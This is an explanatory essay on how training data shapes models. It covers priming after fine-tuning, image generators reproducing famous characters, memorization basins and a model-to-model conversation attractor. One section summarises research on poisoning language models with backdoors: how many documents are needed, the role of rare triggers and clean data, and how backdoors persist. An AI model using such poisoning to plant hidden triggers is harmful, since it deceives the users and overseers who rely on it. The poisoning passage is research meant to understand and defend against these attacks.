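Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, offer an account of where a push spreads. In their simplified model of memory, each subject has an internal representation, called its key. Training on a new fact changes the score of an answer to a different question by

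learning rate × push towards that answer × overlap between the two keys

Surprise affects the second term, while the third determines which other questions are affected. To test this, the researchers taught Qwen 2.5 that invented places were in real countries. Some places had realistic names ("Bergadena"), and others had random identifiers. After 10,000 new facts, accuracy on real facts fell by 10.3 percentage points with the realistic names and 2.1 with the identifiers. After a million, it fell by 39 points with the names and no more than 4 with the identifiers. The experiment measured damage to old facts rather than priming, but the same account would explain why "vermilion" spread more to other colour questions than to questions about countries.

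Low probability alone also doesn't make text leave a lasting trace. Nearly every word in scrambled text is improbable, so it should last longest if large weight updates were enough, but it fades. This is probably because the updates don't reinforce one another. The 200 phrasings of a false fact express the same associations, and Sun and colleagues found that successive blocks of ten presentations changed the weights in similar directions (cosine similarity 0.88). Shuffled words offer few associations that a model could use to predict the next word. Sun and colleagues reported this similarity only for the false facts, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

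A word can also be improbable either because the model spreads its probability over many words or because it puts most of it on a different word. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) distinguishes these cases, calls the second kind "confident conflicts", and identifies them as a major source of forgetting during fine-tuning. For example, after "Mammals originate from the planet", the model gives "Earth" a high probability, so learning "Uranus" means shifting probability away from "Earth". In the middle of shuffled text, where the model favors no word strongly, learning an equally improbable word may not take probability from any word in particular.

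### Reducing priming

Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce priming while the model still learned the text. One, stepping-stone rewriting, spreads the surprise over several words. For example, one original text claimed that the main colour of a ripe banana was vermilion. The rewrite first said that the banana was a bright red-orange instead of its typical yellow, then gave "vermilion" as the more accurate name. This made "vermilion" much less surprising when the model reached it.

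Rewriting the four texts that caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 texts in all, cut the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama. This supports the idea that the keyword's low probability causes priming, although rewriting also changes the text in other ways. Ordinary rewording and adding the consequences of the claim both reduced priming less, so extra variety alone does not explain the drop.

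The other method changes the update instead of the text. After the 20 batches, the researchers compared the weights with a copy saved beforehand and undid the largest 8% of the changes. Priming fell by a median of 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama. Memorization stayed largely intact, and PaLM 2's predictions of Wikipedia text were no worse. The paper reports a reduction of 50–95% across the two methods.

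In the 2024 paper, Sun and colleagues had recommended what looks like the opposite. They discarded all but the largest 15% of weight changes, which almost completely erased the false fact and left the instruction training largely unaffected.

The two methods rank changes produced by different mixes of training examples. In 2024, the researchers pruned the combined changes from 500 steps, or 1,000 examples. At most about 20 of these examples contained the false fact, so the largest changes came mainly from the instruction training, and pruning discarded the smaller changes from the fact. In 2025, the inserted text made up 20 of the 160 examples before pruning, a much larger share, so it probably produced more of the largest changes. The methods also had different goals, erasing a fact in 2024 and keeping it from spreading in 2025.

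A side experiment in each paper supports this explanation. In the 2024 paper, the false fact survived when the researchers kept only the largest 10% of the changes it had caused. In the 2025 paper, keeping the largest 15% preserved both the memory and the priming. The largest changes from a surprising text can therefore preserve the memory of it, even though they look small compared with those from a whole training task.

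In 2024, removing the largest 20% of the false fact's own changes destroyed the model's recall, but in 2025 the memory survived the removal of 8%. The smaller cut may have left enough of the changes to preserve the memory. The tests also differed, because recall required the keyword to be the model's top choice, while the memorization score required only a large increase in its probability. A keyword whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.05 is 5,000 times as likely as before but would probably still fail the recall test.

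### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that, for a simple attack, corrupting a larger model did not take more documents, even though larger models usually train on more text, which dilutes the corrupting documents. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and added documents designed to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The intended behaviour was writing gibberish.

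A few hundred poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The lowest number tested was too few. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the amount of clean data increased a hundredfold.

Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset dilution. That can't be the whole explanation, because the result also held when the researchers trained models of the same size on half or twice the usual amount of text.

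The two findings may conflict less than they seem. On the loss-based test by Wei and colleagues, 256 copies were enough for the maximum score even in the larger corpus, and the effect of dilution was clearest at lower counts. A few hundred poisoned documents that all teach one simple rule may likewise be enough to hide a moderate effect of dilution. The poisoned model also has less to memorize, because it can produce any gibberish, whereas reciting a passage requires the exact words.

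A rare trigger probably helps as well. According to Kaplan and colleagues, a new fact disturbs old ones only to the extent that their keys overlap. This overlap is symmetric, so ordinary text that shares little with the trigger should do little to overwrite what the model learned about it. The random identifiers fit this explanation, since a model could learn a million facts about them with little effect on its knowledge of real places. But Souly and colleagues did not compare rare triggers with common ones, so their experiments cannot show how much rarity contributed.

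Poisoning without a rare trigger offers a partial comparison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested the effect of adding text that favoured one entity over another. In the smallest model, preference for the favoured entity rose by 3.0 percentage points when 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned, by 9.5 points at 0.01% and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. The effect grew gradually, as one would expect if ordinary text about the same entities competed with the poison. However, for a given model, a higher share also means more poisoned text, so these figures don't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the amount. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also uses the share of poisoned data to model how poison damages a model's predictions of clean text.

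Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to implant a backdoor on its own but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The model learned from the clean examples to tie the behaviour to the trigger rather than to the task in general.

A rare trigger isn't enough to teach a model every behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the trigger was also a rare string, but the behaviour was more complex. With a similar number of poisoned documents, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts by the end of post-training. Anthropic likewise limits the finding that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant across model sizes to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours.

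That result describes how many examples a model needs to learn a behaviour when they appear throughout training, and it does not show that the behaviour is permanent. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text alone, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German slowly weakened. The post-training they tried also removed their pretraining backdoors, although they note that earlier research found backdoors more persistent in larger models.

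## How a famous character appears without being named

Famous characters can appear in response to everyday words, because a few of those words together can point to one character and almost nothing else. In poisoning experiments, by contrast, the trigger is usually a string that nobody would type by accident.

### The Snoopy problem

In *Copyright and AI Training*, the copyright scholar Matthew Sag uses the term "Snoopy problem" for generative models' tendency to reproduce distinctive characters. He introduced the term in 2023, arguing that the more abstractly the law protects a character, the more likely a model is to reproduce it. Copyright in a painting mostly protects that one composition, but a drawing of Snoopy in a new pose can still infringe because US courts protect the combination of traits that identifies a character across works. A model that has learned what drawings of Snoopy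 have in common can therefore infringe without copying any particular drawing.

Sag compared how Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, a commercial image generator, reproduce characters and single pictures. When he gave Stable Diffusion the exact caption of a training photograph of macarons and coffee, none of the results matched the photograph. Prompts for a 1936 painting by Salvador Dalí produced imitations of his style but not the painting. Both generators drew a recognizable Snoopy on his doghouse, though Sag found no existing drawing that the images copied exactly.

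Sag attributes this to the features that pictures of a character share. A thousand pictures with "Snoopy" in their captions differ in pose, background and style, but the white body, black ears and round nose recur. The model learns to connect these features with the name, which refers to little else. It learns much less from a single photograph, unless that photograph occurs many times in the training data. Even then, copying is rare. In an experiment that Sag cites, researchers took the captions of 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each caption. They found near-copies of only 109 of the pictures.

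The same thing can happen with a picture that people have often reproduced with small changes. Midjourney generated a close likeness of Banksy's mural of a girl and a heart-shaped balloon even when the prompt described the scene without mentioning Banksy.

The comparison used a few hand-picked prompts, and part of the contrast comes from copyright law. The imitations of Dalí may resemble his paintings about as closely as the new Snoopys resemble the old ones, but copyright doesn't protect a style. Snoopy is also far more common in web images than any one Dalí painting, so the comparison can't separate the effect of Snoopy's distinctive looks from the effect of frequency.

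A model can learn a character without training on the studio's own artwork. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognizable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man from CommonCanvas-XL-C, a model trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. The prompts for Spider-Man named him. The paper describes the training set as free of copyrighted images of these characters, but it also shows training examples for Spider-Man and Mickey Mouse, presumably photographs of costumes, toys or decorations. The guidance scales ranged from 10 to 20, well above the usual 7.5, so the prompts had an unusually strong effect on the images.

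### Finding the words that produce a character

He et al. measured how easily generators produce characters with and without their names in the prompt. They chose 50 popular characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Luffy. They tested five image generators and one video generator, but most of their results come from Playground v2.5, an open image model.

The first measure, DETECT, is the number of the 50 characters that appear in the images made for them. The researchers showed each image to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures, and asked whether the image contained a copyrighted character and which one. The second measure, CONS, tracks whether the image still shows the general kind of thing the user wanted, such as "a cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. A second model estimates the probability that it does, and CONS is the average over all 50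 characters. CONS is needed because a generator that always returned a blank picture would get the ideal DETECT score of 0.

GPT-4V agreed with the majority vote of six judges, all authors of the paper, on 82.5% of 200 test images. Its accuracy fell to 69% when the question named the character to look for, so the researchers left the name out.

When the prompt was just a character's name, Playground v2.5 produced an average of 30.33 of the 50 characters. It produced only 8 when one random letter in each name was replaced, and 1 when three letters were replaced. Adding an irrelevant word such as "dancing" to a correctly spelled name made little difference.

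He et al. use the term "indirect anchor" for a word or description that produces a character without naming it. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of about 60 words without using the characters' names, and these produced about 48% of the characters. To find shorter anchors, the researchers had GPT-4 suggest 50 keywords for each character and ranked the keywords in several ways.

One ranking used the generator's text encoder, which turns a prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings. The researchers ranked keywords by the cosine similarity between each keyword's embedding and that of the character's name, with the most similar first. Another ranking was based on how many captions in LAION-2B, a collection of more than two billion captioned web images, contained both the keyword and the name. The researchers also counted these co-occurrences in text-only collections, including C4 and the Pile.

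LAION captions usually gave the best keywords, probably because image generators train on captions of this kind. The top five keywords from LAION produced an average of 19.67 characters, almost as many as the 60-word descriptions. The top 20 keywords from either LAION or the embedding ranking produced more than the descriptions.

Embedding similarity also helped predict which descriptions would produce the character. The researchers generated 100 descriptions of each character and ranked them by similarity to the name. The top-ranked descriptions produced 24 characters (26 in the paper's appendix), and the bottom-ranked ones produced 16.

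The 48% figure depends on the descriptions as well as on the models. In *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024) repeated the test on three of the same models with new descriptions of about 50 words and a newer detector, and only about 27% of the characters appeared. The drop wasn't simply due to a stricter detector, because when the prompts included the characters' names, it found 39.3 characters in Playground's images, compared with 30.33 in the original study. Some of the new descriptions were also inaccurate. The one for Mario gave him a blue cap and red gloves, so a generator that followed it closely would not have drawn Mario.

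### Why two ordinary words can be enough

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after some evidence, shows how words that are weak clues separately can identify a character together. Suppose that a training set contains a million captioned pictures and that 1,000 of them show Mario. The word "plumber" appears in 20% of the Mario captions and 0.1% of the others, while "video game" appears in 50% of the Mario captions and 0.5% of the others. (These numbers are invented.)

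"Plumber" then appears in the captions of 200 Mario pictures and 999 other pictures, so a picture with that word in its caption has a 17% chance of showing Mario. "Video game" appears in the captions of 500 Mario pictures and 4,995 others, which gives a 9% chance. If the two terms occur independently within each group, 100 Mario captions and about 5 others contain both, so a picture with both terms in its caption has a 95% chance of showing Mario.

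The same calculation is shorter with odds, which compare the number of Mario pictures with the number of others:

odds after the words = odds before × ratio for "plumber" × ratio for "video game"

= (1 ÷ 999) × (20% ÷ 0.1%) × (50% ÷ 0.5%)

= (1 ÷ 999) × 200 × 100 ≈ 20

Odds of 20 to 1 are the same as a probability of 95%.

In this formula, frequency and distinctiveness are separate factors. The odds before considering the words depend only on how common Mario is in the training set, and the two ratios measure how strongly each term points to him. If only 100 of the million pictures showed Mario, the odds would fall to about 2 to 1, and the probability to 67%. Suppose instead that a concept has 50,000 pictures, fifty times Mario's original 1,000, and that two words are each three times as common in its captions as elsewhere. Its odds are (1 ÷ 19) × 3 × 3, or about 0.47, a probability of 32%.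 A distinctive character can therefore be more probable than a common but undistinctive subject, even with far fewer pictures.

Training pushes a diffusion model to reflect how often different images fit a caption, though the model doesn't explicitly count them. If 95% of the pictures that fit a caption show Mario, even the blurry early predictions should contain a reddish patch where his cap belongs, and guidance then exaggerates it. Mario can therefore appear when the user asks for something general, because the training data contained hardly any other examples that fit the request.

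According to this account, a longer description need not be a better anchor, because what matters is how strongly the words point to the character. Chiba-Okabe and Su found an example with Stable Diffusion XL. They generated 40 images from a prompt and calculated their average distance from a picture of Mario:

average distance = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₄₀) ÷ 40

Here each *d* is one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the Mario picture and one generated image. A low average means the prompt typically produces something like Mario. The images for "an Italian plumber" were closer to Mario than those for longer prompts that added details such as a red hat, blue overalls and brown shoes. But adding details to "a mustachioed character", which has no strong link to Mario, brought the images closer to him.

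Chiba-Okabe and Su think that the model strongly associates "Italian plumber" with Mario. Perhaps people who caption pictures of Mario often mention his job but rarely list his clothes, so a long list of clothes in the prompt makes other pictures more likely, such as photographs of people in costume.

The success of the LAION keywords also fits the Bayesian account, but it isn't a direct test. Counting shared captions ranks words by how often they appear with a character's name, regardless of how often they appear elsewhere. "Red" could rank above "plumber" even though it is much weaker evidence of who is in the picture. A more direct test, which He and colleagues did not try, would divide each count by the total number of captions that contain the word.

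### Prompt rewriting and negative prompts

Companies can try to block characters during image generation, without changing the model. In prompt rewriting, which OpenAI's DALL·E 3 uses, a language model replaces the user's request with a new description before the image generator receives it. To imitate this, He and colleagues gave GPT-4 instructions that others had extracted from DALL·E, adapted to emphasize copyright. GPT-4 had to describe a different character with different defining features.

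With rewritten prompts, the number of generated characters fell from 30.33 to 14.33. Rewriting didn't work better partly because GPT-4 often removed the name but kept details associated with the character. For example, it rewrote "Mario" as a man of Italian descent from the world of classic video games, with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. Rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained an average of 0.67 of the character's top five LAION keywords, compared with 0.39 for those that didn't.

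A negative prompt lists things that the image should not contain. It usually enters the guidance formula in place of the empty caption:

guided prediction = negative + w × (conditional − negative)

"Negative" is the network's prediction with the negative prompt as its caption, and "conditional" is its prediction with the user's prompt. Generation now moves away from the unwanted picture instead of an average one. Suppose the network predicts that the spot where a cap would be has a redness of 0.40 without a caption, 0.60 with a rewritten prompt and 0.70 with the negative prompt "Mario, red hat". With w = 3, the setting He and colleagues used for Playground, ordinary guidance gives 0.40 + 3 × 0.20 = 1.00, a bright red cap. Guidance with the negative prompt gives 0.70 + 3 × (−0.10) = 0.40, no redder than without a caption.

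He and colleagues tried several negative prompts in Playground v2.5, both with the character's name as the prompt and with a rewritten prompt. The table shows how many of the 50 characters appeared, averaged over three runs.

| Negative prompt | Name as prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.33 | 14.33 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.33 | 17.33 |
| The character's name | 23.67 | 7.67 |
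| Name and 5 LAION keywords | 20.67 | 5.00 |
| Name, 5 LAION keywords and 5 embedding keywords | 20.67 | 4.33 |

The character's own name and anchors helped as negative prompts, but the general phrase "copyrighted character" didn't. Even with the best negative prompts, the model still generated more than 20 characters when the user's prompts named them. This probably follows from the formula. If the prompt and the negative prompt are both "Mario", their predictions are identical and the difference between them is zero, so the negative prompt removes the exaggeration that guidance adds but leaves the ordinary prediction for Mario.

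Rewriting and negative prompts worked well together. In Stable Diffusion XL they reduced the number of characters from 33.00 to 1.67, and in DeepFloyd IF, another image model, from 33.67 to 2.00. CONS stayed about the same or rose, so users still got the kind of character they asked for, such as a plumber or a cartoon mouse. The combination was less effective in the video generator VideoFusion, where 11.33 of 28.33 characters remained.

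This limits the claim that strong concepts are hard to suppress. A company that controls every prompt can use these two methods to keep most famous characters out of its images, even though neither method removes the characters from the model's weights. People who run an open model on their own computers can skip both.

To block a character with a negative prompt, the company running the image model has to work out which character the user's prompt describes. He et al. assumed it could, then tested this on 200 descriptions of characters and 200 ordinary prompts. A language model classified 95% of them correctly and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the ordinary ones. The test does not show how well the language model would do with prompts as short as "video game plumber".

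Even when the company knows the character, adding its name as a negative prompt without rewriting the user's prompt only partly stops descriptions and keywords from producing it. In one set of runs, the negative prompt reduced the number of characters generated from 21.00 to 10.33 for descriptions, and from 19.67 to 12.33 for five LAION keywords.

Chiba-Okabe and Su's method, PREGen, made the combination of prompt rewriting and negative prompts more effective by selecting the most typical image from a group. It writes 20 variations of the rewritten prompt, generates an image from each with a negative prompt, and returns the image most similar on average to the other 19. With names as prompts, Playground produced 39.3 characters without any protection, 6.7 with rewriting and a negative prompt, and 3.3 with PREGen. With descriptions as prompts, PREGen left no detectable characters in images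 from two of the three models and one character in images from the third.

The method needs 20 images for every one it returns, and its images follow the details of the user's prompt less closely. It also relies on the rewritten prompts being general enough, because if most of the 20 images showed Mario, the most typical one would show him too.

### Newer generators and lawsuits

The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) reports March 2026 tests of three open image generators and eleven commercial ones, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4 and Nano Banana. The 1,809 prompts covered 201 fictional characters, celebrities and company logos. Some prompts named the subject, while others gave only keywords or a description written by a small language model.

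Another model, Qwen3-VL, checked each image for any recognizable character, celebrity or logo. On average, it found one in about 50% of attempts with a name and 27–28% of attempts without a name. The 27–28% figure is not directly comparable with He and colleagues' 48%, because the newer test included lesser-known subjects as well as celebrities, whose likenesses appeared least often, and counted refusals as attempts that produced nothing.

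The open models never refused a prompt, Stability AI's services refused about 1%, and Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused about 50%. Titan, Amazon's Nova Canvas and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused about 80% of prompts that contained a name, and most of the named prompts they accepted were for logos. They refused prompts without a name between a fifth and half as often.

The services don't disclose how their filters work, but this pattern suggests that some of them check prompts against a list of blocked names. They probably use other checks too, since Titan refused 29% of 30-word descriptions and 42% of 60-word ones. In the 2024 study, DALL·E 3 blocked characters' names but let some descriptions through. By 2026, several services were blocking most names, but indirect anchors still worked on every generator that Hoag and colleagues tested.

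Popular subjects appeared 1.7 times as often as less popular ones, although the services refused them slightly more often. This fits the idea that overrepresented concepts are easier to bring out, but Qwen3-VL may also be better at recognizing famous subjects, and popular characters might have more distinctive designs.

The percentages are approximate. On a separate set of labelled images, Qwen3-VL was right 67.7% of the time and tended to report characters or logos that weren't there. Some descriptions were also wrong, including one that gave Wonder Woman golden hair. Hoag and colleagues did not test video generators.

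Film studios have collected examples with even less specific prompts. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and their complaint includes an image allegedly generated from the prompt "Superhero fight scene" (Sterne Kessler, *The Media Empire Strikes Back*). The image includes Spider-Man, according to *Disney and Universal Sue Midjourney*. Warner Bros. Discovery filed its own complaint in September 2025, with images and videos of characters such as Superman and Batman that Midjourney allegedly produced from prompts such as "classic comic book superhero battle" (IPWatchdog, *Warner Bros. Complaint Alleges Midjourney’s Copyright Infringement is ‘Systematic’ and ‘Willful’*, 2025).

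These prompts name a category without describing anyone's appearance, and the generator produces some of the category's most famous members, much as language models asked for a metaphor about time produce a river. If the examples are genuine, they show that this can happen in a commercial service, but not how often, because the studios chose the images and had good reason to pick the most striking ones.

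The cases were still in progress in late 2026. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that on September 29 the court approved a procedure for handing over the images and videos that Midjourney used to train versions 4 to 8. The company must copy them to cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. If the data include captions, the lawyers could count how many pictures captioned as superhero fights show Spider-Man and how many show a superhero nobody owns.

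## Attraction basins and when the term applies

An image generator that draws Spider-Man when the prompt asks only for a superhero fight behaves as if something pulled it towards him. Researchers often call the end point of such a pull an attractor. The word comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which are processes that repeatedly apply a rule to their own last result.

Suppose a process repeatedly moves a number halfway to the nearest whole number. Starting from 3.4, the process gives 3.2, 3.1 and 3.05. Starting from 2.6, it gives 2.8, 2.9 and 2.95. Both sequences approach 3, so 3 is an attractor. Its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it, here all the numbers between 2.5 and 3.5.

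An attractor requires convergence, meaning that different starting points end at the same place, and stability, meaning that small disturbances die out. After a push from 3.05 to 3.3, the next few steps bring the number back towards 3, but a push to 3.6 takes it out of the basin and it ends at 4.

A result can be common without being an attractor. A loaded die may land on six 80% of the time, but each throw is independent of the last, so the die isn't returning to six from an earlier state.

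### How guidance leads to a memorized image

A diffusion model also works on its own last result, removing some noise at each step, although it stops after a fixed number of steps. Different starting noise usually gives different pictures for the same caption. For a few captions, however, Stable Diffusion produces nearly the same picture from almost any noise, and that picture is a close copy of a training image. Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*, argue that such an image is an attractor. They define its basin as all the partly finished images, each at a given noise level, for which

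P(guided generation ends within ε of the training image) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest visual difference that still counts as a copy, and δ is the failure rate they allow. They picture the basin as a funnel that is wide at the start of generation and narrows as the noise falls.

Guidance keeps the image in the attraction basin by exaggerating the difference between the predictions with and without the caption. For a memorized caption, this difference is unusually large in the early steps, presumably because the caption corresponds to one picture instead of many. Exaggerating it moves the image towards the memorized one, and the next prediction points there again. When Jain and colleagues applied guidance from the beginning, the difference stayed large until the end.

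They then generated images with guidance switched off, so that the caption had no effect, but still calculated the difference at each step. It stayed large for a while and then dropped sharply, at a moment they call the transition point. The model produced the memorized image if they switched guidance on before this point, and usually produced a new image that still fitted the caption if they switched it on afterwards.

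One of the paper's examples is a headline about the musician St. Vincent's radio show. The program numbered the noise levels from about 1,000 down to 0 and took 50 steps of 20 levels each. Starting guidance at level 779 or earlier gave the memorized picture, while starting it one step later, at 759, gave a different one. By then the image had probably taken on a rough layout that didn't match the memorized picture, with too little noise left to change it.

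In some fine-tuned models, the transition came at the same level for every caption. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, it varied with the caption and the starting noise, so the researchers tracked the difference during generation and switched guidance on after its first low point.

If the transition comes late, few steps remain for the caption to shape the picture. Jain and colleagues therefore also tried opposite guidance, which makes the guidance scale negative until the transition and then returns it to normal. This briefly steers the picture away from the user's own caption, unlike a negative prompt, which steers it away from some other text. For the earlier pixel, with a brightness of 0.40 without the caption and 0.44 with it, ordinary guidance at 7.5 gives 0.70, no guidance gives 0.40, and opposite guidance gives 0.10.

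The table shows how similar the most copied images were to training images, according to a copy-detection network. One image in twenty scored at least the number given, and a score above 0.5 suggests a copy.

| Model | Ordinary guidance | Delayed guidance | Opposite guidance first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 fine-tuned on 10,000 images | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 fine-tuned on ten classes of photographs | 0.37 | 0.28 | – |
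| Stable Diffusion 1.4 fine-tuned on data with 200 captions repeated 200 times | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 as released, 500 captions known to cause copying | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Both methods worked well on the model fine-tuned on 10,000 images. In the released model, opposite guidance cut the average similarity from 0.55 to 0.26, but the most copied images hardly changed, so some captions still led to close copies. Opposite guidance also left more copying than delayed guidance in the two fine-tuned models where the researchers compared them. However, it scored better on image quality than both delayed and ordinary guidance on the 10,000-image model.

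Neither method needs extra computation during generation, but the caption must first be identified as memorized, because ordinary captions have no transition point. Jain and colleagues suggest checking whether the caption has an unusually large effect at the first step. This check may work less well than it seems. Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, tested a detector of this kind on captions from published lists of memorized and ordinary ones. It scored 0.985, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, but only 0.668 when the text encoder ignored the meaningless padding after each caption. A simple program that looked only at short sequences of letters in the captions scored 0.986, so the lists differ in style as well as in memorization.

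### Testing whether generation can escape

The experiments with delayed guidance are good evidence of convergence but weaker evidence of stability, because switching off guidance for many steps is a large disturbance. Jaziri and colleagues built stability into their definition of a basin. They allow a small push at every remaining step and count a partly finished image as inside the basin only if no sequence of such pushes can prevent a copy. Pushes of that size therefore can't move generation out of the basin once it has entered. Allowing larger pushes makes the basin smaller.

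A basin therefore depends on both the model and how the program generates images. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) also notes that the same starting noise may lead to a copy with one way of choosing the steps but not with another.

Jaziri and colleagues trained a small diffusion model and a small rectified-flow model, which learns a direction from noise to image, on 4,096 grey photographs of faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. Neither model used captions, so neither used guidance. The researchers counted a generated face as memorized if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Many faces met this condition, so a basin can exist without guidance, although guidance can also drive a model into one.

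The researchers looked for the moment of entry by measuring how the network's prediction responds to small changes in the current image. An image with 1,024 pixels can change in 1,024 independent directions. The matrix of responses, called the Jacobian, has a singular value for each direction in a particular set of 1,024, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a change in that direction.

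At first the responses were about equally strong, but at intermediate noise levels one became much stronger than the rest. This pattern was clearer when the model was heading for a memorized image, and only then did the others nearly catch up near the end. This is probably because the network treats any departure from an isolated memorized picture as noise and removes it. With an ordinary face, some changes lead to another plausible face, so the network does not correct changes in every direction equally.

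The researchers then took 5,000 runs that ended in memorized faces and searched for small pushes that would change the outcome. The pushes averaged 0.003 per pixel, on a scale where a clean pixel runs from 0 to 1. The researchers timed them relative to the step where the strongest response began to pull away from the others most quickly. The search found an escape in 96% of runs when it began ten steps before that point, 54% when it began at that point, and 7% when it began ten steps after. Random pushes of the same size almost never worked, even early on. Memorized images thus pass the stability test for random pushes, and later for nearly all carefully chosen ones too. The 7% is a lower limit, because the search may have missed escapes that exist.

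The dominant direction can also be used to steer generation out of a basin. At each step, their method, GeoSteer-DM, reverses the part of the model's update that lies along this direction. In the most heavily trained models, this reduced the share of memorized faces from 51.6% to 7.6% for diffusion and from 60.2% to 8.0% for rectified flow, although it typically turned the update by only about four degrees. Turning the update by the same angle in a random direction left the shares at 50.8% and 58.6%, which is strong evidence that the direction of the change matters, not just its size.

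GeoSteer-DM also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4, although less completely. For 500 memorized captions, the share of images above the copying threshold fell from 30.3% to 9.6%. The images matched their captions slightly less well, and images for ordinary captions also changed somewhat. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) describes an earlier method by Han and colleagues that adjusts the starting noise so that generation leaves the basin sooner. This method reduced the share to 19.1% alone and to 2.5% when combined with GeoSteer-DM.

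A third intervention acts during training by penalizing the strongest response. It cut the share of memorized faces from 8.8% to 1.6% after 60,000 updates, but each update took almost four times as long. A standard measure of image quality worsened slightly, from 54.9 to 59.8. Most of that difference may arise because copies of the reference photographs improve the score. The ordinary model's score worsened to 59.6 when the researchers discarded the copies it had made.

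### What duplication contributes

Duplicate images can create basins, as happened in the model trained on 200 repeated captions. Training on the same images many times had much the same effect in the model fine-tuned on 10,000 images, which copied them because it was trained for 100,000 steps on such a small collection.

In the face models' training data, every photograph occurred equally often, and each pass took eight updates of 512 images. The share of the diffusion model's faces that were copies rose from 1.4% after about 3,750 passes to 51.6% after 37,500. The dominant direction at intermediate noise became more pronounced as copying increased, which suggests that basins form gradually.

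Attraction basins weakened when Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 100,000 images instead of 10,000, and the similarity of the most copied images fell from 0.65 to 0.40. The model picked up the style of the training images but did not always copy them. This fits the earlier finding that memorization depends partly on relative frequency, though the experiment doesn't separate relative frequency from the number of times the model saw each image.

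Duplication alone isn't enough either, since the experiment Sag cites found near-copies of only a tiny share of the heavily duplicated pictures it tested. A strong link between one caption and one picture also seems to matter. In the released Stable Diffusion 1.4, many captions that cause copying consist of the name of a celebrity or film and little else. Jain and colleagues don't know why the model memorized each one, but a caption that few other pictures share is distinctive in the relevant sense.

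### One picture or a whole character

A basin around one picture is different from a general pull towards a character. A memorized caption produces the same picture from different starting noise, while the prompt "Mario" produces many different pictures of him. The prompt "Mario" passes the convergence test only if every recognizable picture of him counts as the same end point.

Even then, it is uncertain whether the character is stable. A small push during generation might have no lasting effect, or it might change the character's pose in the final image. The study by He and colleagues counted how often characters appeared but did not disturb generation partway through. Researchers could extend the definition by Jaziri and colleagues to a character by replacing "copies of a training image" with "pictures that show Mario", then search for the smallest pushes that turn him into a different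 character. Until someone does this, it is safer to describe Mario as highly salient than as an attractor.

A concept can have both kinds of pull. For example, one memorized caption is a headline about Emma Watson being cast as Belle in Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*. A model can link Watson's name with the features that many photographs of her share, and also link this headline with one photograph.

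Some methods can prevent copying while leaving the concept as easy to produce as before. Delayed guidance eventually steers towards the original caption again, so for a caption about Mario it should replace a copied picture with a new picture of Mario. GeoSteer-DM likewise turned memorized faces into other faces.

### Conversations between models

A language model that answers separate requests is like the loaded die. The model wrote each metaphor about time in a separate request, so the river dominates because it is salient, not because the model returns to it after a disturbance. The term "attraction basin" fits better when a model's output becomes its next input.

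Repeated paraphrasing is the clearest case. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), models repeatedly rewrote a text, each time starting from the previous version. The versions settled into stable cycles, often alternating between two wordings. An attractor can be a cycle as well as a single point. The cycles had limited stability, since the researchers could break them by intervening between rewrites.

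The best-known case is a conversation between two copies of the same model. Anthropic reported it in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes tests of the model. In 90–100% of open-ended conversations, the two copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations analysed, an average of 96 times each, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state that had emerged "without intentional training".

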